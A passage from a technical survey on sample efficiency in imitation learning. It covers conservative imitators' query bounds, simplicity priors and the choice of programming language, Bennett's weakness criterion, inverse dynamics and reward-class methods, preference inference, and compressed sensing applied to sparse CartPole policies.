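E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

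where E denotes the average, θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and |A| is the number of actions. The cube appears because the imitator gets evidence about a disagreement between policies only when it asks. The squared disagreement therefore gains another factor of θ.

A finite sum of cubes means queries become rarer but may never stop. For example, if θ_t were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would query the expert about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and continue querying forever. The imitator's action probabilities converge to the expert's in the same cubic sense if it always keeps the true policy.

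### Growth with description length

If an expert of L bits has w = 2^(−L), each extra bit roughly doubles the bound when α is fixed. But α must stay below w, so a longer description also requires a lower threshold. With α = w/100, the bound is about 24 million × |A| × 2^(4L), and each extra bit multiplies it by 16.

Ordinary Bayesian prediction behaves very differently. It averages the predictions of all the policies according to their weights. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the short proof. The average gives the data x the probability

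ξ(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x),

where ν_i(x) is the probability that policy i gives the data. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w times the probability that the true policy gives. Taking logarithms, the average loses at most log₂(1/w) = L bits more than the true policy, however long the data are. The cost therefore grows linearly with description length, as in the Occam bound. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds for predicting with the single most probable policy tend to grow as 1/w.

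| Expert's length in bits | Average of all policies | Most probable policy | Conservative imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 87 | 87 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^104 |

The table leaves out constant factors, and its columns measure different kinds of error, so only the growth down each column is comparable.

Some of the exponential growth is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there are 1,024 deterministic policies with ten-bit descriptions. One is the expert's, and each of the others differs from it at a single step, a different step for each. If α is below 1/1,024, the imitator keeps them all and has to query the expert at each of the 1,023 steps where one of them differs. Each answer eliminates only that policy. Yet the average of the policies loses only ten bits in total, because with k policies left it gives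 the expert's action a probability of (k − 1)/k, and these fractions multiply to 1/1,024.

The expert's weight can also rise much faster. If at each step half of the remaining weight is on policies that disagree with the expert, every answer doubles the expert's weight, and ten answers raise it from 1/1,024 to 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries and using the updated weights as the new prior. They do not know whether the fourth power of 1/w is necessary.

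### The travel agency test

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the expert says yes or no to each of four features, such as a Michelin star or many vegetarian dishes. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 candidate policies. A client leaves if another set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the correct set.

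With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked the expert 487 ± 53 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client left. On average, about 12,288 of the steps contain a request, so the imitator asked the expert on about 4 per cent of requests. In the other steps, every candidate policy does nothing, so the imitator has no reason to ask.

The query bound doesn't explain this success. With 17 possible actions, it limits a sum of cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, but over 32,768 steps that sum can never exceed 32,768. Cohen and colleagues' main result is a different bound, under which events that are very unlikely under the expert stay unlikely under the imitator, provided the environment does not react to whether the expert or the imitator chose an action. For the values in this test, that bound is informative only if the event's probability under the expert is below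 about e^(−6 × 10^19).

The guarantee that the imitator keeps the true policy is much more useful here. The chance of ever losing that policy is at most about five in a billion. As long as the imitator keeps it, it never omits a feature that a client always demands, which would make the client leave at once.

The test shows that keeping likely policies and asking about disagreements can work well with half a million equally weighted candidates. It does not measure the benefit of preferring simple policies, because all the candidates have the same form and the posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues report are consistent with equal prior weights.

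### The choice of programming language

The theorems hold for any prior that gives the expert's policy some weight. A simplicity prior helps only by increasing this weight, w, which it does only if the expert's program is short in the chosen language. Cohen and colleagues say that there is no clear criterion for choosing a language and that their example does not settle where a prior should come from.

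By the invariance theorem, any two general-purpose languages U and V have a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every object x,

where K_U and K_V are the lengths of the shortest programs in each language. To prove it, one writes an interpreter for V in language U. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program produces a U program with the same output, so c is the length of the interpreter. Switching languages can therefore reduce a policy's prior weight by a factor of at most 2^c, apart from normalisation.

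At the earlier rate of about seven demonstrations per bit, a one-kilobyte interpreter would add about 55,000 demonstrations to the Occam bound. For the conservative imitator, even ten extra bits multiply the query bound by about a trillion when α is proportional to w.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with functions on the numbers 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. The function x fits these examples and predicts that 0 maps to 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, reduced modulo 19, fits them equally well but predicts 9. The first is one of the 361 linear functions, and the second is one of the 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². A language with those cubics built in could express the second function in a shorter program than the first. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a proof that, on sequences of any fixed length, a general-purpose language can produce any prior.

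A bound based on counting policies gives no reason to prefer a short list of simple policies to an equally short list of complicated ones, because both lists contain equally few chances for a lucky fit. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* responds to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, whose "Anti-Occam" algorithm considers only the most complex hypotheses.

A preference for short programs can also conflict with what the designer already knows. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an example in which every recorded outcome of a coin is zero. The minimum description length rule chooses "always zero", while Bayes's rule with a suitable prior chooses a fair coin. If only one coin in a billion always produces zeros, twenty zeros in a row are not enough to outweigh that prior, because they favour "always zero" by only about a million to one.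 A code based on those odds would make the two methods agree, but the designer would then be using knowledge about coins to choose the code.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept this dependence and propose choosing the language based on the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Programs can call existing software, data and trained models, so anything the learner can easily retrieve has a short description. For example, "Text of *Hamlet*" is enough to describe the whole play to a reader who knows where to find a copy.

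They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can outperform a Bayesian average over programs in such a language only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This gives a reason for choosing one language over another, but it doesn't show that experts have short programs. The average is also impossible to compute, and the theorem concerns its log loss, not how often a conservative imitator has to ask.

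### Choosing the weakest policy

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* makes the more basic objection that program length depends on how someone writes a hypothesis, not on what it implies about the world. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes a measure based on what a policy permits.

Bennett starts with a vocabulary, a finite set of basic facts that can each be true or false. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together. A completion of a statement contains all its facts and possibly more. A policy is a statement, and its weakness is the number of completions it has, so a policy that rules out less is weaker. Its description length is the number of facts it contains.

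A task consists of inputs and the correct ways of completing them. A policy is correct for the task if, among all completions of the inputs, it permits exactly the correct ones. The learner sees a small task and chooses a policy for a larger, unknown task that contains it. Let u be the number of possible outputs that lie outside the small task, and p the number of those that the policy permits. According to Bennett, the policy generalises to the larger task with probability

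2^p / 2^u.

The weakest correct policy has the largest p and therefore the best chance. In Bennett's counterexample to simplicity, one correct policy consists of the single fact z and another of the two facts j and k. Of the three outputs outside the observed task, the first policy permits none and the second permits two, so the formula gives the policies probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2 respectively. Choosing the shorter policy therefore selects the one with the lower probability.

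The formula assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and what this means depends on which tasks count as different. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) contains a corrected proof, with a footnote crediting Nora Belrose for pointing out that Bennett had miscounted the tasks. The new proof treats tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs. If some groups of equivalent tasks are larger than others, assuming that all tasks are equally likely is different from assuming that all groups are.

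Bennett also compared the two criteria on four-bit binary addition and multiplication. Each operation has 16 correct strings of eight bits, four for the input and four for the output. The program received some of these strings and selected two logical formulas that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. A formula succeeded if it reproduced the full set of 16 exactly when one bit of each string was hidden.

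| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula did better in every case, although the difference for addition with six strings is within the margin of error. Bennett also measured the share of correct strings each formula recovered, but this measure does not count wrong strings the formula permits, so it favours weak formulas.

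Addition and multiplication are highly regular, so the experiment gives some evidence that weakness also helps when tasks are not equally likely. However, it uses only one language, in which formulas combine bits with "and", "or" and "not". In a language with a symbol for addition, the correct rule would have a much shorter description, and the shortest formula might then succeed more often.

### Equally likely tasks and real experts

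In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) renames weakness "freedom" and gives a version of the theorem that is easy to apply to the corridor robot. A policy permits one or more actions in each state. In each new state, the future task requires stop, drive or both, each with probability 1/3. The policy succeeds if it permits every action the task requires.

Each of the sixteen rules that fit the recording permits exactly one action per state, so each succeeds with probability 1/3 in any one of the four unrecorded states and 1/81 in all four. Weakness therefore cannot distinguish the obstacle rule from the rules that drive the robot into the obstacle. The weakest policy permits both actions in every unrecorded state and succeeds with probability 1, but it does not determine which action the robot should take when it meets the obstacle. Bennett notes that the theorem measures compatibility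 with future demands and does not penalise extra permitted outputs.

The difficulty comes from assuming that all tasks are equally likely. Under the 2023 formula, the larger task then requires each outside output with probability one half, whatever the learner has observed. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for functions: if all functions are equally likely, the data provide no information about the value at an unseen input. Permitting as much as possible is then a sensible choice, because the demonstrations provide no information about new states. Imitation is useful only if they do provide such information. For example, if experts always followed rules based on a single reading, the four recorded states would be enough to establish the obstacle rule with certainty, and a learner with a simplicity prior would find it.

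Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, defends equal probabilities as impartial because the environment does not favour any goal. That may be true of a world without agents, but an imitator learns from experts, whose goals and training make some policies far more common than others. Bennett (2026) acknowledges that a different distribution of demands can reverse the ranking of policies, and notes that the measured freedom of a policy depends on the vocabulary. Weakness therefore does not avoid the problem of choosing a language.

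An experiment in the 2026 paper shows the effect of the assumption. Bennett trained generative models on examples in which some of twelve outputs were much more common than others, then tested them on new examples in which all twelve were equally common. Models selected partly for freedom had a success rate of 0.389 on the new examples, compared with 0.317 for models selected by their score on the original distribution. On the original distribution, the rates were 0.765 and 0.787, respectively.

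Bennett's 2024 paper also suggests why simple policies often generalise well in practice. People design languages, and natural selection shapes organisms, so that widely useful behaviours have short descriptions. Simplicity then accompanies good generalisation without causing it. On this account, a simplicity prior can still let an imitator learn from fewer demonstrations if the experts' policies are short in the designer's chosen language.

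## Whether expert policies are simple

A simplicity prior helps an imitator only if experts tend to have short policies, but there is reason to doubt that good policies are short. Only a few policies can have short codes, because shorter codes take up more of a fixed total probability. Expected reward has no such limit, so discovering that one policy has a higher reward than expected doesn't lower the reward of any other. A policy's reward also doesn't depend on how concisely it is written. A thermostat that looks up each temperature in a long table keeps a room as warm as one that applies a single threshold, as long as both switch at the same temperature.

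### Simple problems with complicated solutions

One reply is that an optimal policy need be only slightly longer than a description of the problem it solves. Let M describe a decision problem completely, including its dynamics (how the world responds to each action) and its reward. A program can contain M followed by a fixed procedure that works out the best policy for whatever problem it receives. Therefore

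K(π*) ≤ K(M) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, π* is the policy that the procedure finds and c is the length of the procedure. The constant c is the same for every problem, so a world with short rules and a short goal has a short optimal policy.

The inequality covers only the optimal policy that the procedure returns. If several actions are equally good, other optimal policies can choose among them in complicated ways. The policy of a courier who always takes a shortest route, but chooses arbitrarily between equally short ones, may need a much longer description than the street map does. The inequality also doesn't cover experts who make mistakes, since a description of their behaviour has to include the mistakes.

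A more serious limit is computation. A program for perfect chess can be short, because the rules take up only a few pages and the program can simply search every possible continuation, but no computer could finish that search. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs decision problems from 3-SAT, the puzzle of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part logical conditions. It proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute the dynamics and reward of these problems, but that computing the optimal policy is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute that policy in a reasonable time for all large cases. The gap in difficulty between computing the dynamics and reward and computing the optimal policy may be wider still when the agent sees only part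 of the state, because the best action can then depend on everything it has seen so far.

This doesn't contradict the inequality, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. But a robot has to act within a fraction of a second, so its designer will give it a policy that runs quickly, such as a neural network of fixed size. The shortest policy of that kind may be far longer than the description of the problem. Real experts use heuristics instead of exhaustive search. Applying a heuristic h to the problem gives a policy of at most about K(M) + K(h) bits, which is small if h is a rule of thumb but may not be if h took years of practice to acquire.

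Some problems have optimal policies that are both short and quick to run. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* reviews proofs, dating back to the 1960s, that in many inventory and queueing problems the optimal action changes in only one direction as the state changes. A shop, for example, might reorder whenever its stock falls below a certain level. Describing that level takes far fewer bits than listing an action for every possible stock level.

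### Choosing actions and predicting them

Another reply is that simplicity matters for learning even if it has no value in itself. Suppose an agent tries a million policies for a few episodes each and keeps the one with the highest average reward. That policy probably scored highest by luck, and considering fewer or simpler policies reduces that risk.

This is a reason for caution about noisy reward estimates, so it concerns prediction. On this view, only prediction needs Occam's razor. An agent benefits from a simple rule for predicting each action's reward, but the policy it derives from that rule can be as complicated as the task requires. Common practice in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, partly fits this view. Several leading algorithms give the policy a bonus for varying its actions, while penalties on weight size usually apply to networks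 that predict rewards or the results of a search. A simple policy may have a separate advantage when others have to anticipate the agent's actions, as drivers do on the road.

An imitation learner tries to predict what the expert would do. It divides a fixed amount of probability among candidate policies, so Occam's razor applies whether or not simple policies earn more reward. Whether a simplicity prior helps depends on which policies experts actually have. An expert might follow a simple policy out of habit even though a complicated one would do better, and the prior would then help the learner imitate that expert. If experts' policies are usually complicated, the same prior slows the learner down.

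### Compressible action sequences

Some evidence suggests that successful behaviour in physical tasks is regular. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, report that the action sequences of a simulated two-legged walker became more compressible as it learned. Walking repeats the same few movements, so a compression program can replace most of the sequence with references to earlier parts. However, they present this as an illustration of their algorithm, which rewards compressible sequences, so this is weak evidence that learning makes behaviour simpler without such a reward.

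Their main experiment tested whether a preference for compressible actions helps an agent learn. They started from Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC, a standard algorithm that already gives a bonus for varied actions, and made two versions that favour regular sequences:

- LZ-SAC compresses the recent actions with and without the latest one, using the file-compression program LZ4. The more the latest action adds to the compressed length, the less reward the agent receives.
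- SPAC trains a small neural network to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones, and gives the agent more reward for actions that the network predicts well.

A fourth agent, MIRACLE, favours individual actions that it uses often but ignores their order. Saanum and colleagues trained all four on eight simulated control tasks, such as running, swimming and reaching, for a million steps with five random seeds each.

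LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE in most of the tasks, and often finished with a higher score. At worst it matched SAC. SAC still did worse when its incentive to act randomly was halved, so the benefit doesn't come only from acting more predictably at each step. SPAC did better in two tasks, but in the hopping, running and walking tasks its policy received only about 75 per cent as much reward as LZ-SAC's. The SPAC policy behaved more simply, holding some joints at a constant setting and switching others between two extremes. A preference for simplicity can therefore reduce reward when it is too strong or of the wrong kind.

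Noise in the observations cut LZ-SAC's reward to 28 per cent of its noise-free level and SAC's to 30 per cent, so the two lost about the same proportion. LZ-SAC still earned the most at every noise level, which Saanum and colleagues attribute partly to its preference for compressible sequences, but it also started from a higher score.

In another test, the agents chose the first 15 actions of an episode normally and then stopped observing the world. The compression program chose the remaining actions, favouring those that added little to the compressed length. In the running and walking tasks, this earned more reward than choosing actions at random or by their overall frequency. Repeating a few steps of a gait without further observations thus achieves part of what the full policy does.

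The agents had a reward signal, a million steps of practice and no demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure how many demonstrations a simplicity prior would save. A short policy also doesn't always produce compressible actions, and compressible actions don't always come from a short policy. "Drive towards the light" is a short policy that produces an irregular series of turns in a cluttered room, while a steady gait may come from a long policy that also handles stumbles. Demonstrators are often people, and Saanum and colleagues cite psychological research in which people rely on compressed policies and group their actions into chunks. However, robots that learn from human demonstrations often need large networks.

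### Inferring an action from its result

The inequality above compares a policy with the dynamics and the reward together, and either of those may be much simpler than the policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where part of the dynamics is simple. The learner has a few demonstrations with recorded actions and many recordings, such as videos, that show only the states. It uses the demonstrations to learn an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from two successive states. It can then fill in the missing actions in the recordings and train a policy to imitate them. Alternatively, it can learn from the recordings to predict the expert's next state, then infer which action leads there.

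In a maze, the rule for inferring the action from the change in position is very simple. If the agent moves from (x, y) to (x′, y′), a linear classifier can score "right" as x′ − x, "left" as x − x′, and the two vertical moves as y′ − y and y − y′. It then chooses the action with the highest score. After a step to the right, "right" scores 1 and every other action scores 0 or less. The classifier has sixteen weights, eight of them zero and the rest 1 or −1. It works in any maze of any size unless the expert walks into a wall, which leaves the position unchanged and makes all four scores zero. The expert's policy, by contrast, has to choose the correct move at every position, and no linear rule can do this in a large maze.

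Morin and colleagues tested mazes of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 cells, each with a fixed goal. With enough data, a linear inverse dynamics model became perfectly accurate, but a linear policy never did. A five-layer network could learn the policy perfectly, but it needed more data than the linear inverse model, and the difference grew with maze size. When the policy and the inverse model both used the same five-layer network, the inverse model still did better, even though it had twice as many inputs. Morin and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

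They then changed the goal's position between demonstrations. A cloned policy had to take the goal as an input, but the inverse dynamics model could ignore it, since a step to the right looks the same wherever the agent is going. In an open grid, the expert chose at random between moving right and down. Cloning from little data earned less reward as these choices became more random. The policy trained with inferred actions was much less affected, because the action could still be inferred exactly from each move.

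The route in these experiments is still complex. An inverse dynamics model does not determine where to go, so in the maze tests Morin and colleagues supplied the expert's true next state. In practice, the learner has to infer the route from the recordings that lack actions. The method needs fewer labelled demonstrations because it learns the route from data that is easier to collect.

The advantage should shrink when the dynamics are more complex, and results from sixteen video games fit this. Using the model to label recordings clearly beat cloning in nine games and helped little or not at all in the others. On average, the gain was larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses a button than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms. In two simulated robot tasks, with about 5 per cent of the available demonstrations labelled, methods based on inverse dynamics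 beat cloning in most comparisons. The largest gain came from pushing a block with a round tool, where the action is just the tool's location.

### Simple goals

The goal may also be simpler than the policy, particularly when many actions are equally good. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that sees questions, each with one correct answer from an expert, and has to answer new questions correctly. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording. If 100 questions have two correct answers each, 2^100 different deterministic experts would answer all of them correctly. Specifying which of these experts gave the demonstrations can take 100 bits, even if the definition of a correct answer is very short.

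Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the reward, rather than the expert's policy, belongs to a small class. When the expert is optimal, this is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Each policy defines a reward that counts an answer as correct if the policy might give it, so a small class of policies yields an equally small class of rewards. A small class of rewards need not yield a small class of policies, because a single reward can have infinitely many optimal policies.

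Minimising the log loss can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose there are two possible rewards and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the first reward only 0 is correct, and under the second both answers are. If the first reward is the true one, every demonstration shows the answer 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A learner that minimises the log loss over all policies optimal under either reward will copy the answers it has seen, but it may answer 1 to every new question, even though 0 is correct under both rewards.

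Their algorithm turns this idea into a general method for rewards that mark each answer as right or wrong. It starts by giving every candidate reward a weight of 1, and for each question it does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rewards that mark it correct.
2. It sees the expert's answer and eliminates every reward that marks that answer wrong.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining reward that marks its own answer wrong.

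The learner is never told whether its answer was correct. The algorithm removes the rewards that favour the learner's answer but not the expert's, and doubles the weight of those that favour the expert's but not the learner's. The total weight cannot grow, because the removed rewards weigh at least as much as the others did before doubling. Each wrong answer doubles the weight of the true reward, which can never exceed the starting total |R|, the number of candidates. The learner therefore gives at most log₂ |R| wrong answers, or ten with 1,024 candidate rewards, however complicated the expert's choices among correct answers are.

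This result treats a whole answer as one action, so the learner doesn't have to learn how its actions affect its environment. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extend the comparison to tasks with many steps and unknown dynamics. In adversarial imitation, the learner practises in the environment without seeing any reward. One part of the algorithm searches a class of reward functions for one under which the expert does better than the learner, and another part improves the policy under that reward. The aim is to do nearly as well as the expert under every reward in the class.

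The learner learns the dynamics from its own practice, so it needs demonstrations only to learn about the reward. The table compares how many demonstrations are enough to bring regret below ε, ignoring constants and lower-order terms, when the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and σ² measures how much the total reward varies by chance.

| Expert and environment | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation |
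|---|---|---|
| Random expert | σ² log\|Π\| / ε² | σ² log\|R\| / ε² |
| Deterministic expert, random environment | log\|Π\| / ε | σ² log\|R\| / ε² |
| Both deterministic | log\|Π\| / ε | log\|R\| / ε |

In the first and last rows, the method with the smaller class needs fewer demonstrations. In the middle row, cloning has an advantage because it only has to match the expert's actions, while the adversarial method has to estimate how often the expert reaches each situation. Since σ² can be as large as 1/4, at a regret of 0.01 the logarithm of the policy class's size could have to be about 25 times that of the reward class's before adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations. If the reward class contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations because it can maximise that reward directly.

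Li and colleagues also compared the methods on three simulated bodies, using 64 demonstrations for each and averaging over three random seeds. The scores are total rewards.

| Body | Expert | Behaviour cloning | Their adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 5,816 |

Searching over rewards instead of policies cannot explain all of the large difference for Humanoid, because two earlier adversarial methods that also search over rewards scored only 1,614 and 2,014. The new method additionally learns a model of the dynamics, and all three adversarial methods learn by interacting with the environment, unlike cloning. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the reward in these tasks has a shorter description than the policy.

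The expert's complexity may not matter if the learner can get information about the reward directly. Foster and colleagues prove this for a two-step task in which the expert acts at random in a complicated way, so that log |Π| is of order N. The learner acts for itself and, in each state it reaches, finds out how much total reward the expert would go on to earn after each possible action. With high probability, it can match the expert's performance after a number of episodes that doesn't depend on N. It only has to learn which actions are valuable, which is easier in this task than learning the expert's exact probabilities.

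The learner needs both to act for itself and to see the action values. If it must return a policy from the class, it needs on the order of N demonstrations when it has only recordings, even if these include the action values. It needs a similar number of episodes when it acts for itself but sees only the expert's chosen actions. The task is artificial, and the result doesn't show how often real experts have complicated policies but simple action values.

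### Goals and errors

Looking for the simplest goal that explains the expert's behaviour, as these methods might suggest, works poorly if the expert makes mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. A learner that knows the policy π tries to recover the pair (p, R), but any reward function fits π if the planner is strange enough.

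The operator of the corridor robot, who stops at obstacles and otherwise drives, could fit any of these descriptions:

- The operator wants to avoid collisions and plans sensibly.
- The operator wants collisions and always plans for the opposite.
- The operator wants nothing, and the planner produces this policy whatever the goal.
- The operator gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

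A simplicity prior doesn't select the first description. If a planner and reward function fit the policy, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so every such pair is at least about as long as the policy. The last two descriptions need little more than the policy, so they are among the shortest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the second description has nearly the same length as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language in which these basic operations are short.

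A machine that infers the wrong reward function from behaviour could perform badly under the true one. An existing result shows that, for any policy the machine might follow, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the greatest possible. If behaviour rules out no reward function, the machine cannot rule out that this is the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably longer than the shortest ones, because it would have to specify every human bias precisely, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. This is open to dispute, since the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may work by pursuing goals with limited foresight. In that case, the true pair could be nearly as short as the degenerate ones.

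Even then, the reversed pair would remain. Under a simplicity prior, a ten-bit difference in length would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter pair, but the theorem doesn't show which pair is shorter. More observations can't help either, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone.

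The same fact doesn't affect imitation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner can already predict the person's actions perfectly, and all the pairs they compare give the same action in every state. Pairs that agree on the recorded states but differ elsewhere describe different policies, so a simplicity prior can rank them and more demonstrations can tell them apart. Adversarial imitation can also match an expert without identifying the true goal, though it then has no basis for trying to do better. If its class of rewards contains both a reward and its negative, the learner has to do at least as well as the expert under both, so it must earn exactly the same amount.

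## Experiments with sparse weights

An expert's policy may depend on only a few of the many features a learner could use. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows how much this kind of sparsity can reduce the data needed when the measurements are suitable. Lou and Zhao's *Compressed imitation learning* applies this idea to policies.

### Compressed sensing

Let x be a list of d unknown numbers. A measurement multiplies each number by a known coefficient and adds up the results. Together, m measurements give

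y = Ax,

where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one measurement. With fewer than d measurements, infinitely many lists fit. But if only k of the numbers are non-zero, far fewer than d measurements can be enough, even if nobody knows which k they are.

The usual method picks the list with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) among those that fit. For example, given the single measurement x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, it picks (0, 1), which contains a zero, whereas minimising the sum of squares gives (0.4, 0.8). However, (2, 0) is just as sparse and also fits, so if it were the true list, the method would give the wrong answer from this one measurement.

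Each measurement also has to mix many of the numbers. If five of 500 numbers are non-zero, reading 23 of the 500 one at a time would return only zeros 79 per cent of the time. The restricted isometry condition states what is needed:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every sufficiently sparse x,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries and δ is a small number. In other words, measuring a sparse vector roughly preserves its length. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) applies the condition to vectors with up to 2k non-zero entries, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors can have that many. If two different k-sparse vectors gave the same measurements, A would turn their difference into zero, which the condition forbids.

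Matrices of independent, normally distributed coefficients very probably meet the condition with about k ln(d/k) rows. For d = 500 and k = 5, this is about 23 measurements before constants, which matter at this scale. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) cites a bound of 2k ln(d/k) + 5k/4, or about 52. A stricter guarantee, in which one set of measurements works for every sparse vector, requires up to 357 by Rudelson's formula in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*.

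### From signals to policies

Lou and Zhao replace the unknown signal with the weights of a policy. Each action a has its own weight vector w_a and gets the score w_a·φ(s) in state s, where φ(s) is the list of the state's features. The policy takes the action with the highest score. The features of the recorded states replace the rows of A.

In the simplest version, the expert reveals its action values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action. Each value is then a linear measurement of the weights. Real experts seldom reveal such numbers, so a second version uses only the expert's actions. It minimises

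‖w‖₁ + λ‖w − w_target‖₂

subject to w_a·φ(s) > w_a′·φ(s) − ε for every recorded pair (s, a) and every other action a′. The first term is the L1 norm of all the weights. The constraint makes the expert's action score highest, with a small tolerance ε for an expert who makes mistakes.

Without the second term, the best solution would be to set every weight to zero, which minimizes the L1 norm and makes all actions tie, as the tolerance allows. Removing the tolerance wouldn't help, because dividing all the weights by a million would shrink the norm without changing the ranking of actions. Lou and Zhao therefore pull the weights towards a vector of random numbers, w_target.

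With this solution, the nonzero weights may partly reflect the random targets rather than the features that matter to the expert. If λ is small, setting every weight to zero is still optimal. As λ grows, the weights with the largest random targets are the first to move away from zero, unless the constraints prevent this. Repeating the fit several times with different random targets would show whether the same features keep nonzero weights.

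### The CartPole tests

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns one point per step, up to 200. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Lou and Zhao turned these four variables into 500 random nonlinear features and trained an expert by reinforcement learning for about 10,000 episodes. The imitator received 21 state-action pairs, about a tenth of one full episode.

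When the imitator saw the expert's action values, it scored about 157 on average, but when it saw only the actions, its play was nearly perfect. One possible reason for this odd result is that a policy only needs to rank the actions correctly, so matching the expert's exact values is harder than necessary. The weights recovered from actions were also sparse, while those recovered from action values were not. The difference between the imitator's scores for the two actions correlated with the expert's at 0.8 when it saw action values and 0.73 when it saw only actions, so closer agreement on values doesn't explain the better play.

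A third test used a neural network with a very wide last layer. Lou and Zhao trained it by reinforcement learning for 1,000 iterations, too few for good play. They then used about 20 expert pairs to find sparser weights for the last layer, with the existing weights as the target. They report a significant improvement but did not compare it with ordinary training of that layer on the same pairs.

Behaviour cloning needed well over 500 pairs for consistently perfect play. Lou and Zhao conclude from this that their method needs at least ten times fewer pairs. But they barely describe the cloning baseline, and they held it to a stricter standard than "nearly perfect". They also did not test the same 500 features without the sparsity term, so the advantage could come from the features, the constraints or the tuning. The work was a course project on a single task.

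Tuning is a particular concern because the method has two settings, λ and ε. Lou and Zhao propose choosing them with data that the agent collects itself, but the count of 21 pairs excludes that data. Even random search works well in CartPole. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested 10,000 random linear policies on the original four variables, and more than 3 per cent solved the task. At that rate, trying 100 such policies would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, without any demonstrations.

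Prior knowledge can also replace demonstrations in tasks like this. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to write the weights of control networks without data or training. The study used five tasks, including CartPole, and in four of them the written networks beat networks trained by reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps. These written networks all implemented textbook controllers.

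### Measurements of one bit

An expert's choice between two actions reveals only which has the higher score, that is, the sign of (w₁ − w₀)·φ(s). Recovering a sparse vector from such signs is called one-bit compressed sensing. The signs don't depend on the vector's magnitude, so only its direction is recoverable. The direction is enough for a policy, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any action.

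Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, gave the first efficient method with a nearly optimal guarantee. It minimises the L1 norm subject to matching every sign, and excludes the zero solution by fixing the sum of the absolute scores. An imitator could use the same constraint in place of a random target. With normally distributed features, the number of measurements needed is of order

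k log²(d/k) / δ⁵,

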